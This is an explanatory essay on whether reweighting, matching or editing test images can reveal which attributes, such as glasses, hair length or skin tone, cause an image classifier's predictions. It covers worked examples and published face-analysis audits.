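# Can reweighting test data show which image attributes cause a model's predictions?

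## What reweighting a test set does

An image classifier is a trained model that takes a picture and returns a score or a class, such as a guess at the age, gender or occupation of the person in it. People who audit these models often want to know which visible properties of a picture change the result. For example, would the model have given a different answer if the person had not worn eyeglasses, or had shorter hair? An auditor usually has the finished model, which the auditor can run but does not retrain, and a set of test images that human annotators have labelled for the properties in question. One way to answer the question with these is to reweight the test images. The auditor gives some images more weight than others, so that the images with eyeglasses and those without have the same weighted mix of ages, skin tones and other labelled properties. The auditor then compares the model's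 weighted average result in the two groups.

An audit of face analysis shows why a step like reweighting might matter. In 2017 researchers tested three commercial systems that classify faces by gender on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a collection of portraits from the websites of six national parliaments in Africa and Scandinavia. They found much higher error rates for dark-skinned women than for other groups. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) points out that hair length and skin tone are correlated in those portraits, and that almost none of the light-skinned women have short hair. If short hair makes a classifier more likely to take a woman for a man, hair length could explain part of the difference in error rates between skin tones. An engineer who attributes the whole difference to skin tone may collect the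 wrong training pictures.

### Outputs, differences and effects

An attribute is a nameable property of what an image shows, such as eyeglasses or hair length, which annotators record as a label. A denotes the attribute under study (1 if the image has it, 0 if not), Z all the other labelled attributes together, X the image itself, and f(X) the model's output. The model receives only X, while A and Z are labels the auditor uses to describe the image.

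Balakrishnan and colleagues, like many people who study bias, look mainly at error rather than output. They compute error by comparing the model's prediction with the correct label, which in their case is what human observers reported. An attribute can be associated with more errors without changing any output, because images with that attribute may have different correct labels.

The raw difference is the difference in mean output between images with and without the attribute:

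E[f(X) | A=1] − E[f(X) | A=0]

Anyone can compute this from a labelled test set. But most test images are observational data, taken from websites or archives without anyone setting their attributes. People who wear glasses differ from people who don't in other ways, and the model may respond to those. A confounder is a feature that goes together with the attribute without being its effect, and that itself changes the output. Singh, Balakrishnan and Perona (2021), in *Matched sample selection with GANs for mitigating attribute confounding*, give an example from CelebA-HQ, a public set of 30,000 celebrity photographs. The men in it are on average older than the women, so if a face recognition system makes more mistakes on young people, it is hard to tell whether age or gender is responsible. Statisticians draw a confounder with one arrow to the attribute and another to the output. The survey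 *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* uses the standard term "back-door path" for the resulting connection, which is a route from attribute to output that begins with an arrow pointing into the attribute.

What the auditor would like to have is the causal effect of the attribute, the average change in output that would follow from setting the attribute differently in the scene or image. Judea Pearl's do-notation keeps this apart from the raw difference:

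E[f(X) | do(A=1)] − E[f(X) | do(A=0)]

The ecological study *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system* explains the two notations as "observing" and "doing". Conditioning on A=1 means looking only at the people in the test set who were wearing glasses, whereas do(A=1) means imagining everyone in the test set with glasses and averaging the output over all of them.

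This is an average, so it can be zero even when the attribute affects individual predictions. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) describes an invented population of twenty people in which a heart transplant changes the fate of twelve, six for the worse and six for the better, so the average effect on deaths is zero. Adding glasses could likewise raise a model's score for some faces and lower it for others, with an average effect of zero.

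### The weights

Reweighting tries to get at the causal effect by breaking the link between A and Z. An image with attribute value a and other labels z receives the weight

w = P(A=a) / P(A=a | Z=z)

where the probabilities are simply shares of the test set. The numerator is the share of all images that have the value a, and the denominator is the share among images whose other labels are z. If glasses are rarer among the young than in the set as a whole, a young person with glasses gets a weight above 1. Course notes from UC Davis' *Chapter 12* give this quantity its usual name, the stabilized weight. A simpler version has 1 in the numerator. The stabilized weights spread less widely and average exactly 1, but as long as the auditor divides each group's weighted sum by that group's total weight, both versions lead to the same two means, since P(A=a) is constant within a group and cancels.

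After weighting, A and Z are independent. The weighted mean output for the images with value a then equals

Σ_z P(Z=z) · E[f(X) | A=a, Z=z]

Images with attribute value a and combination z of the other labels make up a share P(z)·P(a | z) of the test set. Multiplying by the weight cancels P(a | z) and leaves P(z)·P(a). The total weight of all images with value a is P(a), so dividing by it leaves P(z) as the weight on the mean output for that combination of labels. The result is an average of the mean outputs within each combination of the other labels, using the mix of combinations found in the whole test set. The adjusted difference is this average for A=1 minus the same average for A=0. It is defined only if there is overlap, meaning that every combination z occurs both with and without the attribute. Otherwise, one of the means has no images to average.

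*Causal Inference* proves the same equality and notes that the proof does not refer to counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened under a different setting of A. The equality is a fact about shares and averages. Survey researchers do closely related arithmetic without asking a causal question. *A causal inference framework for poststratification*, for example, uses a Korean cohort of 10,030 adults to estimate how many people smoke after the sample is adjusted to match the age and sex mix of the national census. The calculation does not assume that age or sex causes smoking.

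A weighted sum becomes a causal claim when someone equates it with a do-expression. *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* gives one such equation. For any cause X and outcome Y, P(Y | do(X)) equals the same kind of weighted sum, provided that the variables in the sum include all the direct causes of X. The sum can be computed from a table of data, but the condition is a claim about the world, and the assumptions behind it need a separate argument.

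### Glasses, age and professors

Suppose a model looks at portraits and returns "professor" or "not professor". The test set has 1,000 images, 600 of young people and 400 of old people. Of the young, 100 wear glasses; of the old, 300 do. The model says "professor" for 20% of the young and 60% of the old, whatever they wear. (A model that responded to age group alone and always gave the same answer to the same input could not split the young 20 to 80. So imagine that it assigns each young face a probability of 0.2 and each old face 0.6, and draws its answer accordingly.)

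| Group | Images | Called "professor" | Weight | Images after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, young | 100 | 20% | 2.4 | 240 |
| Glasses, old | 300 | 60% | 0.533 | 160 |
| No glasses, young | 500 | 20% | 0.72 | 360 |
| No glasses, old | 100 | 60% | 2.4 | 240 |

Before any weighting, the model labels 20 young and 180 old people with glasses as professors, or 200 out of 400 (0.50). Among people without glasses, it labels 100 young and 60 old people as professors, or 160 out of 600 (0.267). The raw difference is 0.233, but this alone doesn't show that glasses make the model more likely to label someone a professor.

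Glasses appear in 40% of all images but in only one sixth of the images of young people, so each image of a young person with glasses gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.167 = 2.4. Three quarters of old people wear glasses, so each image of an old person with glasses gets 0.4 / 0.75 = 0.533. The same calculation for people without glasses gives 0.6 / 0.833 = 0.72 for the young and 0.6 / 0.25 = 2.4 for the old. After weighting, the groups with and without glasses are each 60% young and 40% old, like the whole test set, as the last column of the table shows. The weighted mean is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.36 with glasses and 0.36 without, so the adjusted difference is 0.

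Balancing still gives a nonzero difference when the model responds to glasses. Had the model added ten percentage points for anyone in glasses, the raw difference would have been 0.333 and the adjusted difference 0.10, the amount added. Balancing also makes the result less precise, because it now depends heavily on the 100 young people with glasses and the 100 old people without. By the usual formula (the squared sum of the weights over the sum of their squares), the 400 images with glasses carry about as much information as 242 equally weighted ones.

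In this example, glasses can also be associated with fewer errors among old people without affecting the model's answers. Suppose that 60% of old people with glasses are in fact professors, compared with 20% of those without. The model answers at random for old faces, with the same probabilities whether or not the person wears glasses, so it will be wrong for 48% of the first group and 56% of the second.

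### Matching and resampling

Matching aims for the same balance by pairing each image that has the attribute with a similar image that lacks it, then dropping the unpaired images. Resampling draws a new test set from the old one, picking each image with probability proportional to its weight.

Unlike the weights above, matching can change the population under study. In the glasses example, one-to-one matching within each age group keeps 100 pairs of young people and 100 pairs of old people. Half of the remaining images show old people, so both means become 0.40 instead of 0.36. The means are still equal because glasses make no difference at either age. If glasses mattered more for the old than for the young, matching and reweighting would give different answers, each correct for its own mix of ages.

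Something similar seems to happen in *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025), which studied a face recognition model on mugshot-style photographs. The model scores how similar two photographs of the same woman are, and its scores were lower for Caucasian women than for African American women. For each pair of photographs of a Caucasian woman, the researchers looked for a pair of an African American woman with the same difference in facial brightness between the two photographs. They then kept the pairs with the smallest brightness differences. The distance between the two groups' score distributions fell by 24.2% with 10,000 pairs per group and by 46.8% with 1,000. The researchers matched the groups on brightness difference at both sizes, so better balance on that measure can hardly explain the further fall. But the smaller sample contained more evenly lit pairs,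 with a mean brightness difference of 0.5 rather than 5.0. The smaller gap therefore describes pairs with nearly identical lighting and may not hold for other pairs.

Balancing can also widen a performance gap between groups. Singh and colleagues paired photographs of celebrities whom annotators perceived as female and male, with 500 images in each group. They used the internal coordinates of a face-generating network to find faces alike in attributes such as pose, background and skin colour. Differences in age, smiling and race shrank considerably, but makeup stayed unbalanced, probably because the dataset has very few men who wear it. The face recognition models they tested did worse on the women before matching, and the gap was larger afterwards. They attribute the increase to confounders in the full set that had hidden part of the gap.

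The auditor chooses which features to balance and can easily leave out one that matters. *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* (2023) warns that comparisons of accuracy between demographic groups may be unreliable if the test set does not control for head pose, which an auditor focused on demographics might not think to balance.

### Why the zero is right

In the glasses example, the adjusted difference of zero is the correct causal answer. If all 1,000 people wore glasses, 600 would still be young and 400 old, and the model's mean output would be 0.36. The mean would be the same if no one wore them. Reweighting also gives a difference of zero because the model responds only to age, and age has a label, so balancing on that label removes all of the raw difference.

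However, the table doesn't show that the model responds only to age. We know that only from the story. The heart transplant example in *Causal Inference* is similar. Seven of the thirteen people who received a transplant died, as did three of the seven who did not, but after weighting by how ill they were beforehand, the risk is 0.5 in both groups, a difference of zero. If doctors had assigned the transplants by lottery, with one set of odds for critical patients and another for the rest, that difference would be causal by design. If the same twenty rows came from ordinary hospital records, the weighted difference would still be zero, but interpreting it as causal would require assumptions that can't be confirmed from the rows.

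An auditor's test images are much more like the hospital records. A real network receives every pixel, so its input includes things that no label mentions, such as the backdrop, and usually nobody can list what it responds to. What can the auditor conclude about the glasses?

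## The case that balanced comparisons can show causes

The auditor can conclude that glasses make no difference to the model's average output if three conditions hold. Epidemiologists rely on the same conditions when they estimate a drug's effects from ordinary patient records. Defenders of reweighting can add that a trained model is in some ways easier to study than a patient.

### Three conditions and what follows from them

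Let Y be the model's output f(X). Each test image has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what the model would return if the person wore glasses, and Y(0) is what it would return if the person did not. The causal effect is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], which is the earlier difference of do-expressions in another notation. The auditor sees only one of the two outputs for each image, because the person was photographed either with glasses or without.

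The first condition, consistency, is that an image's actual output equals Y(1) if the image shows glasses and Y(0) otherwise. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines this with the assumption that the treatment has only one version. That assumption is an idealisation for glasses, because rimless lenses and thick black frames may change the output by different amounts. Y(1) therefore has no definite value until someone specifies which glasses the person wears.

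The second condition is overlap, which the adjusted difference needs anyway: every combination of the other labels must occur both with and without glasses.

The third condition is no unmeasured confounding. Among images with the same other labels, those with and without glasses must have the same distribution of potential outputs, or (Y(0), Y(1)) ⟂ A | Z. The labels need not include everything the model responds to. For example, an unlabeled red backdrop might raise the output, but the condition would still hold as long as red backdrops were equally common with and without glasses among images with the same other labels.

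From here the derivation takes three lines, for a = 1 or a = 0:

E[Y(a)] = Σ_z P(Z=z) · E[Y(a) | Z=z]

= Σ_z P(Z=z) · E[Y(a) | A=a, Z=z]

= Σ_z P(Z=z) · E[Y | A=a, Z=z]

The first line splits an average into averages within each combination of labels, which is always valid. The second uses the absence of unmeasured confounding: among images with labels z, those with attribute value a have the same average Y(a) as the others, so their average equals the average for the whole group. Overlap guarantees that such images exist. The third line uses consistency to replace the imagined output with the real one. The result is the weighted mean from the glasses-and-age example, and subtracting its value for a = 0 from its value for a = 1 gives the adjusted difference. *Adversarial Balancing for Causal Inference* (Ozery-Flato, Thodoroff and colleagues, 2018) derives the weights the same way.

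The auditor can check overlap, at least roughly, by looking at which combinations of attributes occur, but cannot confirm the third condition from the labels and outputs alone.

### What a fixed model makes easier

A patient's prospects can influence their treatment. If doctors give a drug to people who are already getting worse, the drug can seem to cause deaths. A classifier's output can't influence whether the person in a photo wears glasses, because the photo existed before the model ran on it. However, if someone chose the test images based on the model's outputs, for example by using images it had flagged, that selection can create a link between glasses and other features that affect the output.

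One patient's treatment can also affect another patient's outcome, as when a vaccinated person protects the neighbours. When a fixed model processes each image separately, one image can't affect the output for another. Patients drop out of studies, but the auditor can get an exact output for every image and rerun the model if a file goes missing.

The remaining problem is confounding, and here too the auditor has an advantage over an epidemiologist, who may never find out what a patient ate twenty years ago. The auditor has the image, which contains everything that affects the classifier's output. If a colleague suspects that the backdrop matters, annotators can go back and label it.

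### Balancing the inputs of a network

Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, applied this reasoning to neural networks. They took each input in turn as the treatment and balanced the other inputs, using only a record of the network's inputs and outputs. Most of the inputs are continuous, so there are no two groups to equalise. They instead used weights intended to remove the association between the input under study and the rest, then estimated the effect with a regression on the weighted data. They compared six ways of finding the weights and counted an effect as real if its p-value was below 0.05.

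Their first dataset was artificial, with 1,000 records and twelve features. Three of the features determined the correct class. Those three were all close to 1 in one class and all close to −1 in the other, and the other nine were noise. All six methods found effects for the three features. Khademi and Honavar report no effects for the other nine, but their table gives the twelfth feature a p-value of 0.04 under four of the six methods. One false positive among nine features is unsurprising, since nine independent tests at the 0.05 level would produce at least one about 37% of the time.

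The test was easy, though, because the noise features are unrelated to the three that matter, so plain correlations would have picked out the same three. A harder test would use a network that responds to the first feature but ignores the second, even though the two nearly always agree. The estimated effect of the third feature also ranges from 0.54 to 2.26 depending on the method, which suggests trouble with the correlated features.

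The second dataset was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a network that takes 784 pixels as input and predicts a digit. Khademi and Honavar trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress each test image into ten numbers, then estimated each number's effect on the predicted digit. All six methods identified the same numbers as important, two of them for the digit 3. When the researchers set either of those two to zero and rebuilt the image, it no longer looked like a 3. When they kept only those two, the image was distorted but recognisable. They judged this by looking at the rebuilt images; running the classifier on them would have given stronger evidence about the classifier.

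The third network predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from age, gender and sixteen measurements of a patient's voice. The methods agreed on some inputs but differed greatly on others. These are four of the eighteen sets of estimates. The jitter inputs measure irregularity in the timing of the voice's vibrations.

| Weighting method | Age | Jitter (Abs) | Jitter:RAP | Jitter:DDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
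| Covariate balancing propensity score | 16.12 | −13.21 | −2,713.96 | 2,536.11 |
| The same, non-parametric | 15.20 | −38.50 | 23,826.27 | 2,307.36 |
| Propensity score, boosted models | 15.65 | −16.84 | −3,561.39 | 3,591.26 |
| Optimization-based weights | 16.81 | −60.94 | 3,054.57 | −3,029.24 |
| Propensity score, generalized linear model | 15.56 | −36.24 | −4,775.70 | 4,850.61 |
| Propensity score, super learner | 15.54 | −36.16 | −4,803.89 | 4,879.72 |

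The last two columns lack overlap because DDP is, by the usual definitions, exactly three times RAP. Once RAP is fixed, DDP cannot vary, so its separate effect cannot be estimated from the data. The software presumably returns a number only because the recorded values are rounded. In five of the six rows the two estimates nearly cancel, as one would expect if each method divided a single influence arbitrarily between two copies of the same measurement.

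Khademi and Honavar advise trusting the estimates on which the methods largely agree and questioning the others. That rule supports the age effect but casts doubt on the estimates in the last two columns. Agreement gives some reassurance about the weighting, but all six methods balance the same inputs, so they would all miss the same hidden confounder.

### Why the full inputs leave nothing hidden

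Khademi and Honavar list the absence of unmeasured confounders as an assumption that data cannot verify. But this assumption is true by construction for a model's complete inputs.

Suppose a model computes f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ). Setting the first input to x and leaving the rest alone gives the potential output f(x, X₂, …, Xₙ). This output is the same for every record with the same values of X₂ to Xₙ, so within such a group it cannot be associated with X₁ or anything else. Smoking may well affect a patient's voice without appearing in the records, but it can affect the prediction only through the model's inputs. When X₂ to Xₙ are held equal, it can do so only through X₁.

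*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes this precise by separating an object's true features from the values plugged into the algorithm. The true features may cause one another in any way. The calculation requires no causal knowledge except that the plugged-in values cause the output.

One of their examples also shows where balancing fails. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and let the two inputs always be equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. The function ignores x₂, yet the raw difference in output between records with x₂ = 1 and x₂ = 0 is 1. Balancing on x₁ can't correct this, because no record has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. But anyone who can run the function can enter that combination and see that the output is 0, the same as for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. Janzing and colleagues recommend calculating effects this way, by setting the input of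 interest, drawing the others from their usual joint distribution, and averaging the outputs.

So in the setting where hidden confounding is impossible, someone with access to the model has little need to reweight the data. Reweighting is useful if only a log of past inputs and outputs survives.

A causal effect found this way is an effect on the model's output. Khademi and Honavar are somewhat reassured that their findings on age and voice agree with medical research, but a network could ignore age even if age worsened the disease. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) makes the reverse point that an effect on a model's output does not generally indicate causation in real life. An auditor of a face classifier can accept both points because the audit is about the classifier.

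### From inputs to named attributes

A network takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers. Attributes such as eyeglasses are not among these inputs, but are labels that annotators give to some images. Two images can have all the same labels and still differ in nearly every pixel.

This breaks the step of the proof that treats the potential output Y(1) as a single number among images with the same labels Z, because lighting, posture and background still vary among those images. Suppose that at every age, half of the people with glasses and a fifth of those without pose in front of a bookshelf, and that a bookshelf raises the output by 0.2. The adjusted difference is then 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.06, even if the model ignores glasses. The MNIST experiment has the same problem, since the classifier received 784 pixels and the analysis balanced only ten numbers derived from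 them.

The auditor can't balance the whole image instead of a few labels, because the image determines whether it shows glasses. Gui and Veitch (2022) explain this problem for text in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, using the example of whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. The text contains all the possible confounders, such as topic and writing level, so adjusting for the entire text would account for them. But the text also determines whether the email is polite, so given the full text, the probability of politeness is 0 or 1, and no text exists in both a polite and a rude version.

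They divide the text into a part that reflects only the politeness and parts that also depend on other things, and adjust only for the latter. To do this, they train a language model to predict the outcome twice from each text, once as if it were polite and once as if it were rude, and use those two predictions as the variables to balance. They report much less bias than with a simpler method that models the outcome alone. The approach still needs overlap in the parts it adjusts for. This seems plausible for glasses, because the rest of the face need not reveal whether someone is wearing them. It's less plausible for an attribute such as perceived gender, which shows in the jaw, hair, clothes and makeup.

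The conflict also arises outside texts and pictures. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, point out that researchers like to adjust for many variables because this makes a hidden confounder less likely, but each added variable also helps predict who received the treatment. Similarly, an auditor who adds labels for backdrop, pose and clothing makes the third condition more plausible but overlap harder to achieve.

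### Four ways to balance many labels

With one label, such as age group, the auditor can find the weights by counting the images in each group. Twenty yes-or-no labels allow more than a million combinations, most of which will have no images in any real test set. The auditor then has to approximate the weights, and the usual methods differ in what they balance.

Propensity weighting estimates the propensity score, P(A=1 | Z), usually by logistic regression, and uses the estimate in the denominator of each weight. As Ben-Michael, Feller and colleagues (2021) write in *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference*, only weights from the true score balance the full distribution of the other variables, including their combinations. But the score has to be estimated, and if the regression has the wrong form, the groups stay unbalanced. Scores near 0 or 1 also produce very large weights. Lin, Chao and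 colleagues (2023) add in *Balancing Approach for Causal Inference at Scale* that even a correct model balances the groups only in expectation and can leave them uneven in a given sample. Analysts often respond by adjusting the model until the balance looks good, but the model with the best balance in one sample isn't necessarily the correct one.

A covariate balancing propensity score still uses the regression, and its coefficients are chosen so that the weighted averages of the labels agree between the groups. According to *Covariate balancing using the integral probability metric for causal inference* (2023), the averages should agree even if the regression has the wrong form, but in simulations by Lin and colleagues the method could still leave the groups poorly balanced.

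Entropy balancing does without the regression. The analyst lists the averages that should agree, and the method finds the most even set of weights that makes them agree exactly, by minimising Σ w log w. In its original form it reweights only the images without the attribute to resemble those with it, so it estimates the effect for images that have the attribute. Zhao and Percival (2015), in *Entropy balancing is doubly robust*, prove that the answer is right in large samples if either of two things is true: the outcome is a linear function of the balanced variables, or the propensity score follows a logistic regression on them. (This assumes, as usual, that there is no unmeasured confounding.)

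Both methods can fail when the model's prediction depends on a combination of labels. For example, half of the people with glasses might be young with long hair and half old with short hair, while half of those without glasses are young with short hair and half old with long hair. Each group is 50% young and 50% long-haired, so a method that balances these two averages changes nothing. If the model returns 0.8 for young people with long hair and 0.2 for everyone else, the means are 0.5 with glasses and 0.2 without. The adjusted difference is 0.3, even though glasses have no effect. The balance check on the two averages looks perfect, but the two groups have no combination of age and hair length in common.

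Matching compares whole images or whole sets of labels, so it can balance combinations of attributes as long as close counterparts exist. Its weakness is that two images that are close by the chosen measure may still differ in something the model responds to. It also discards any images it can't pair.

Training a classifier to tell the balanced groups apart is a useful check for all four. Ozery-Flato and colleagues turn this check into a weighting method. They repeatedly raise the weights of the images in one group that the classifier misclassifies as members of the target population, which makes the weighted group harder to tell from that population. Under certain conditions, the error in the estimated mean is at most the sum of a term for how well the classifier can still tell the two apart, a term for how uneven the weights are, and sampling error.

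Weights are also useful for an audit because they don't depend on the outcome, an advantage Lin and colleagues mention for business data. An auditor can choose the weights before running any model and then use the same ones for several models, which removes the temptation to keep adjusting them until the result looks interesting.

### Matched celebrities

Singh and colleagues paired photographs of female and male celebrities to try to balance features for which they had no labels. The photographs came from CelebA-HQ, which has 30,000 images of 6,216 people. For each photograph, the researchers found a list of numbers from which StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic faces, would produce nearly the same picture. They treated photographs with similar numbers as similar faces. When annotators compared two pictures of one celebrity, they said the pictures showed the same person 66.7% of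 the time if one was a reconstruction and 68.3% of the time if both were real.

The researchers then matched in two ways. Distance matching paired the closest woman and man first, then the next closest, using each celebrity only once. It also required a face recognition model to rate the two faces as similar and each person to have a second photograph in the set. This kept 1,000 images. Propensity matching used a logistic regression to predict perceived gender from the StyleGAN2 numbers, then paired women and men whose predicted probabilities differed by no more than 0.1. This kept 1,210 images. Propensity matching also reduced most of the differences between the groups, and it seemed to do slightly better on eyeglasses and makeup, which distance matching had left unbalanced.

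The face recognition test used only the distance-matched images. Singh and colleagues ran three open-source models, each of which turns a face into a list of numbers, and measured the distance between the lists for two photographs of the same person. A good model gives a small distance. All three models did worse on women, and this is the gap that widened after matching.

Confounders in the full dataset may have hidden part of the gap, as Singh and colleagues suggest, but there are other possible causes.

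Distance matching balanced the difficulty of the two recognition tasks as well as the faces. Where a celebrity had several photographs to choose from, the researchers picked second photographs for the woman and the man that were about equally different from their first ones. Evening out the difficulty may account for some of the wider gap.

Makeup is another possible cause. In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied how often a system fails to recognise that two photographs show the same person. Balancing the amount of visible face reduced women's apparent disadvantage, and balancing makeup as well brought their error rate below men's. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) found that the accuracy gap largely disappears when the test images of women and men are balanced on hairstyle. These studies used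 different photographs and models from Singh and colleagues, so they don't refute the larger gap, but they suggest that the result can change direction depending on which features researchers choose to balance.

The propensity model raises a separate problem. In cross-validation, it predicted perceived gender correctly for 97.15% of images left out of the fitting. This accuracy implies weak overlap, although Singh and colleagues treat it as a sign that the scores are good enough for matching. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if every propensity score lies between η and 1 − η, no classifier using the same information can be right more often than 1 − η. An accuracy of 97.15% therefore limits η to at most 0.0285. Among images with the same StyleGAN2 numbers, on average fewer than 3 in 100 would have the opposite gender label from the rest.

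The surviving pairs are therefore unusual. If a woman and a man have nearly the same predicted probability of being male, then either both are close to 0.5 or the model misclassifies one of them. The model fitted to the whole dataset misclassified 1.9% of images, or about 570, which is probably why the procedure found a similar number of pairs, 605. The propensity-matched set seems to consist largely of people who look to the model like members of the other group, each paired with someone who looks typical of that group.

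### What thin overlap costs

Even where overlap holds, it can be thin. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², roughly indicates how much precision is lost to uneven weights. In the glasses example, the 400 images with glasses were equivalent to about 242 equally weighted ones. For the 600 without glasses, the squared weights sum to 835.2, so they are equivalent to about 431. In the error bound of Ozery-Flato and colleagues, the term for uneven weights depends on the inverse of the effective sample size.

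If only 10 of the 600 young people wore glasses instead of 100, each of the ten would get a weight of 18.6, and the 310 images with glasses would give a weighted mean about as precise as one from 27 equally weighted images. If the model changed its answer for one of the ten from "not professor" to "professor", the weighted mean would rise by 6 percentage points.

Simulations in *Propensity score weighting under limited overlap and model misspecification* (2020) show a similar pattern. Even with a correct propensity model, the typical error of propensity weighting was about two thirds larger with moderate overlap than with good overlap, and the share of confidence intervals containing the true effect was 87% instead of 92%.

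Trimming and overlap weighting are two common remedies. Trimming drops images whose propensity score e is too close to 0 or 1, for example below 0.1 or above 0.9. Overlap weighting keeps every image but weights it by the probability of the opposite label, so an image with glasses gets weight 1 − e and an image without glasses gets weight e. No weight can exceed 1, and the comparison gives the most weight to the kinds of images that are about equally likely to have glasses or not.

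When the test set has ten young people in glasses, overlap weights raise the effective sample size of the images with glasses from 27 to about 253. The effective sample size of the images without glasses falls from about 452 to 128, but the standard error of the difference still drops by nearly half if outputs vary equally in all groups. But the comparison then describes a different population, because the weights raise the share of old people from 40% to 88%.

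This matters whenever the effect differs between groups. Suppose glasses raise the output by 10 percentage points for young people and 30 for old people, and the average effect in the test set is 18 points. Overlap weights give about 28. Trimming at 0.1 gives 30, because only one in sixty young people wears glasses and so all of them are removed. Under the three conditions, all three numbers are correct causal effects, each for a different mix of people. An auditor who reports 28 without saying which mix it describes will mislead readers who assume it describes the test set.

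Medical researchers sometimes have a good reason to study the overlap population. *A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection* (2024) reports the argument that patients with scores near 0.5 may be those for whom treatment guidelines are unclear, but it also notes that this population can be hard to describe. The argument is weaker for photographs, because no one is deciding which of the people in them should wear glasses.

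Liu and colleagues distinguish gaps in overlap that arise by chance in a small sample from structural gaps, which come from the population. More photographs would help where there are only ten young people in glasses. CelebA-HQ also has almost no men with makeup, but that gap looks structural, and collecting more celebrity portraits of the same kind would mostly add more men without makeup. To learn how makeup changes a model's output for those men, someone would have to put makeup on them or edit it into their pictures.

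## The case that the image itself must be changed

An auditor with a finished classifier can take a photograph of a man, add makeup to it, run the classifier on both versions and compare the outputs. Epidemiologists rely on patient records because they can't make the equivalent comparison, which would require both giving a patient a drug and withholding it. On this view, the auditor has no reason to infer the effect of makeup from photographs of other people, who also differ in ways that nobody has labelled.

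Balakrishnan and colleagues describe the choice as one between observation and experiment. They point out that medicine and the social sciences deal with confounders by manipulating the variable of interest and holding the other inputs fixed.

In symbols, let e₁(x) be the image x edited so that the person wears glasses, and e₀(x) the same image edited so that the person does not. The auditor computes

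E[f(e₁(X))] − E[f(e₀(X))]

over the test images, and each image supplies both outputs. In the bookshelf example, where balancing gave 0.06 for a model that ignored glasses, editing would give 0, because each person keeps the same backdrop in both versions, whether or not anyone thought of labelling it. The test set doesn't need overlap either. It can contain no young people in glasses at all, as long as the auditor can add glasses to the ones it has.

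In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2026) also argue from theory that finding out what an attribute does to a prediction requires data from interventions. They draw on Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions: what goes together in the data, what happens if someone intervenes, and what would have happened in a particular case had things been different. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, data from one level almost never settle questions at a higher one.

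But the theorem concerns data without further assumptions. Balancing adds the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, and the theorem shows only that balancing needs an assumption of that kind. The theorem also applies to editing models, as Penzel and Denzler acknowledge, because those models learned what a face with grey hair looks like from collections of pictures.

### A thousand grids of faces

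Balakrishnan and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2020, using a face generator that newer tools have since surpassed. Another group had already changed skin colour in real photographs but judged that changing hair length this way would take too much work, so Balakrishnan and colleagues generated their faces from scratch.

The researchers used StyleGAN2, the same network whose lists of numbers were later used to match celebrities. They generated 5,000 random faces, had annotators label them, and fitted a linear model for each attribute that predicts the label from a face's numbers. Each linear model gives a direction in which to move the numbers to change its attribute, such as hair length or skin tone. At first the directions overlapped, so shortening the hair also made a face look more masculine. The researchers corrected this by subtracting from each direction whatever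 it shared with the others. A step towards shorter hair then leaves the linear models' predictions for gender, age and the other attributes unchanged. The correction covers only attributes that have a label and a direction of their own.

They picked 1,000 random faces, moved each to a neutral point, and from there generated all eight combinations of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. This gave 1,000 grids of 2 × 2 × 2 images, or 8,000 images in all.

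Annotators then rated every image for seven attributes and for how fake it looked, with five ratings per question. The researchers used these ratings rather than the attributes the generator was supposed to produce, because annotators saw some of the intended women as men. They dropped images that looked fake or whose gender, skin tone or hair length was ambiguous, which left 5,713. They also dropped images of children and teenagers, since parliaments have none, and analysed the remaining 5,335.

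They trained two gender classifiers to test, both using ResNet-50, a standard image network. They trained one on CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs, and the other on FairFace, whose makers tried to balance it by race, gender and age. On the portraits of parliamentarians, both classifiers made by far the most errors on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had.

The grids gave a different picture. Among faces of the same gender and hair length, Balakrishnan and colleagues found no consistent difference in errors between light and dark skin. Both classifiers made more errors on women with short hair than on women with longer hair, while hair length hardly mattered for men. To separate the attributes, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the errors:

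log [P(error) / (1 − P(error))] = β₀ + Σ βⱼxⱼ

Each xⱼ is 1 if the image has a certain feature, such as short hair or a beard, and 0 if it doesn't. βⱼ is the change in the log odds of an error associated with that feature. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had significant coefficients. The variables for light and dark skin had the two smallest coefficients of the seventeen.

The portrait results suggest adding dark-skinned women to the training set, whereas the grid results suggest adding long-haired men and short-haired women of all races. The grid results also suggest adding children and teenagers, on whom the classifiers had a different pattern of errors.

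### What the grids refute

The portraits and the grids lead to different conclusions about skin tone, but this isn't a comparison of balancing with editing, because the portrait result is a raw difference in errors between groups defined by gender and skin tone. No one had reweighted the portraits for hair length.

Balancing the portraits on hair length would have had little success, because short-haired, light-skinned women and long-haired men are so rare that the portraits barely satisfy overlap. An auditor who tried it would have noticed the missing combinations and had no grounds for blaming skin tone. The study is therefore good evidence against treating raw differences as causes, and it shows that a generator can supply combinations that a test set lacks. It doesn't show that balancing fails where overlap holds. Testing that would require balancing a larger set of photographs on hair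 length, makeup and age, then checking whether the difference between skin tones remains.

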